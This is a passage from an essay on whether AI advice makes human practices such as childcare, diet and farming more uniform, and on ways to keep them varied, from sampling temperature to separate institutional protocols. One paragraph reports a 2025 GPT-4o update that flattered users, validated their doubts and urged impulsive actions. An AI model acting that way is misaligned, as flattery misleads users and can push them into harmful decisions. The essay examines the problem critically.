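Kremer and colleagues report that the navigation app Waze sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. Waze gets the result from the driver's phone within the hour, and if the route is slow, the driver loses a few minutes.

An AI company that wanted to test advice on childcare or diet would need users' consent, data on what happened to them, a measure of success other than approval, and a willingness to give some users advice that may be worse. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which reports a trial in Kenyan clinics, gives an idea of the effort involved. The researchers obtained written consent from patients and followed them for 14 days. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. Scale was a bigger obstacle than consent, because detecting a modest effect on deaths or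 hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. The trial also didn't test different pieces of advice against each other, because it compared AI with no AI.

AI companies already experiment on their users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a promising new model to a small number of people and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they use it. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o did well in these tests, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it, found that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it three days after the release. Having different versions and comparing them was not enough, because the company used the wrong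 measures to compare them.

Some research has come closer to measuring results. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI combined records of real ChatGPT use with a controlled experiment on emotional well-being. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), participants discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o. They readily followed its advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of a control group. These studies show that researchers can follow up with people after a conversation, but neither involved a provider varying its advice among ordinary users to learn which advice works.

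The last requirement is the hardest to defend. Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. But in the example, the sixth person tests B only when A is known to be worth at least 4.45, so she gives up A for a gamble worth 0 on average. That may be acceptable for recipes or routes, but it would be very hard to justify for a baby's sleeping position unless the adviser tested only options that experts considered about equally good.

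### Making the answers more varied

Developers can make a model's answers more varied without tracking any results. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The program raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If a model gives one word a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, a temperature of 2 changes the split to 75 and 25.

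Adding randomness helps if the two answers are equally good. If the rarer one is dangerous, two and a half times as many people now receive it, and all the harm falls on them. In a long answer, much of the randomness only changes the phrasing. Jiang and colleagues used a sampling setting meant to increase variety, and most pairs of answers were still very similar. In Wright and colleagues' study, letting models read web pages widened the range of claims, but answers that make different claims can still give the same recommendation.

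Other methods change how developers build or use the model. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on groups that include both people and AI, reports that combining a language model with an evolutionary search program can sustain open-ended exploration. Artists have also trained models on small collections they chose themselves, to avoid the style that large models share. These methods have produced more varied images and texts. There is no comparable evidence that they make practical advice more varied, and small specialised models would probably make more mistakes when giving it.

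### What users can do

Users can ask for several options. Suppose a chatbot offers everyone the same five, half of the users take the first, and the rest divide evenly among the other four. Two randomly chosen users would then do different things 69 per cent of the time, compared with never if they had all followed a single recommendation. The differences would be in what users do, not just in wording. The drawback is that each user has to choose, perhaps without knowing how.

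A list that looks varied to one person may add little new to the population. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the group's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. In another experiment, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Ideas developed without AI were all unique, but 94 per cent of those developed with ChatGPT shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers with access to five AI ideas instead of one produced stories that were only slightly less alike.

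Users lose little by using several models, except some accuracy if the extra models are weaker. Youngblood and colleagues report that networks combining models such as GPT and Claude gained some diversity in a story-writing task. This gain would carry over to practices only if the models recommended different actions, and leading models often share their most common answers and their mistakes.

There is a good reason to form one's own view before asking a model. Ghafouri argues that a model's first answer anchors people's later thinking and limits their search for alternatives. The influence can outlast the conversation. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased program went on to repeat its mistakes without it. Someone who writes down her own plan before asking at least has something to compare with the answer. But this evidence is indirect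 and doesn't show that the habit keeps people's practices different. The habit also takes effort, and the resulting advice will be worse for people whose first idea is bad, like the mother who would only boil her manioc.

### Which mixtures of people and AI stay varied?

Most studies of AI and variety collect work from people who never meet. Youngblood and colleagues think these studies miss much of what matters, because people in a real population build on one another's work. In experiments that allow this, groups that mix people and AI sometimes keep more variety than groups of only people or only AI.

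In one experiment, members of a network repeatedly chose and rewrote their neighbours' stories. AI-only networks were the most diverse at first, but networks that mixed people and AI agents overtook them over successive rounds. The AI agents discarded most of each story to make something new, while people kept its characters and plot. In a different task, where groups searched for good solutions, people explored widely, while models on their own settled on a single strategy in 99 per cent of rounds. Chains in which people and models took turns did better than chains of only people or only models, and kept more variety than the model-only chains.

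AI can also add variety to what people do by introducing a practice they would hardly ever discover themselves. Researchers placed three AI players in the first generation of players in a game whose best strategy only about one person in 600 found alone. The strategy spread and survived through four later generations made up entirely of people. However, the players could learn from a score, which parents and farmers often lack.

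More randomness is not always better. In a game where players had to choose colours different from their neighbours', programs that occasionally made random choices helped people out of dead ends, but only if the programs were well placed in the network and the amount of randomness was small. The simulations of randomised and personalised advice similarly suggested that the value of varied advice depends on how well it fits the recipient.

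Youngblood and colleagues conclude that the mixture of humans and AI matters more than whether AI is present. The claim is plausible, but nearly all the evidence comes from stories, images and games. Nobody has tested how different mixtures of human and AI advisers affect a population's childcare or farming.

### Keeping separate methods

Hospitals, farming services and professional schools can preserve variety more directly by maintaining their own methods. Staff follow their clinic's protocol, so two clinics with different protocols differ in practice, not just in wording. This measure has better historical support than the others. Hong Kong's separate custom and Avon's early change of advice helped reveal the danger of putting babies to sleep on their fronts, and Go openings were most varied when players belonged to many small communities.

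A shared AI model can still support different practices in different places. In the Kenyan trial, the developers instructed GPT-4o to follow Kenya's national treatment guidelines. They could give the same model another country's guidelines, or a single hospital's. Varying the guidelines this way has an advantage over random variation, because an institution knows which method it used and may already keep records of its patients.

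Keeping different methods harms the people served by whichever institution has the worse one, and most of them will not have chosen it. Institutions can limit the harm by comparing results regularly and dropping a method once the evidence against it is clear. They also need a reason to keep a method that differs from the chatbot's usual advice. A midwife who departs from that advice and loses a baby will have to explain her decision, while one who followed it can point out that everybody else did the same.
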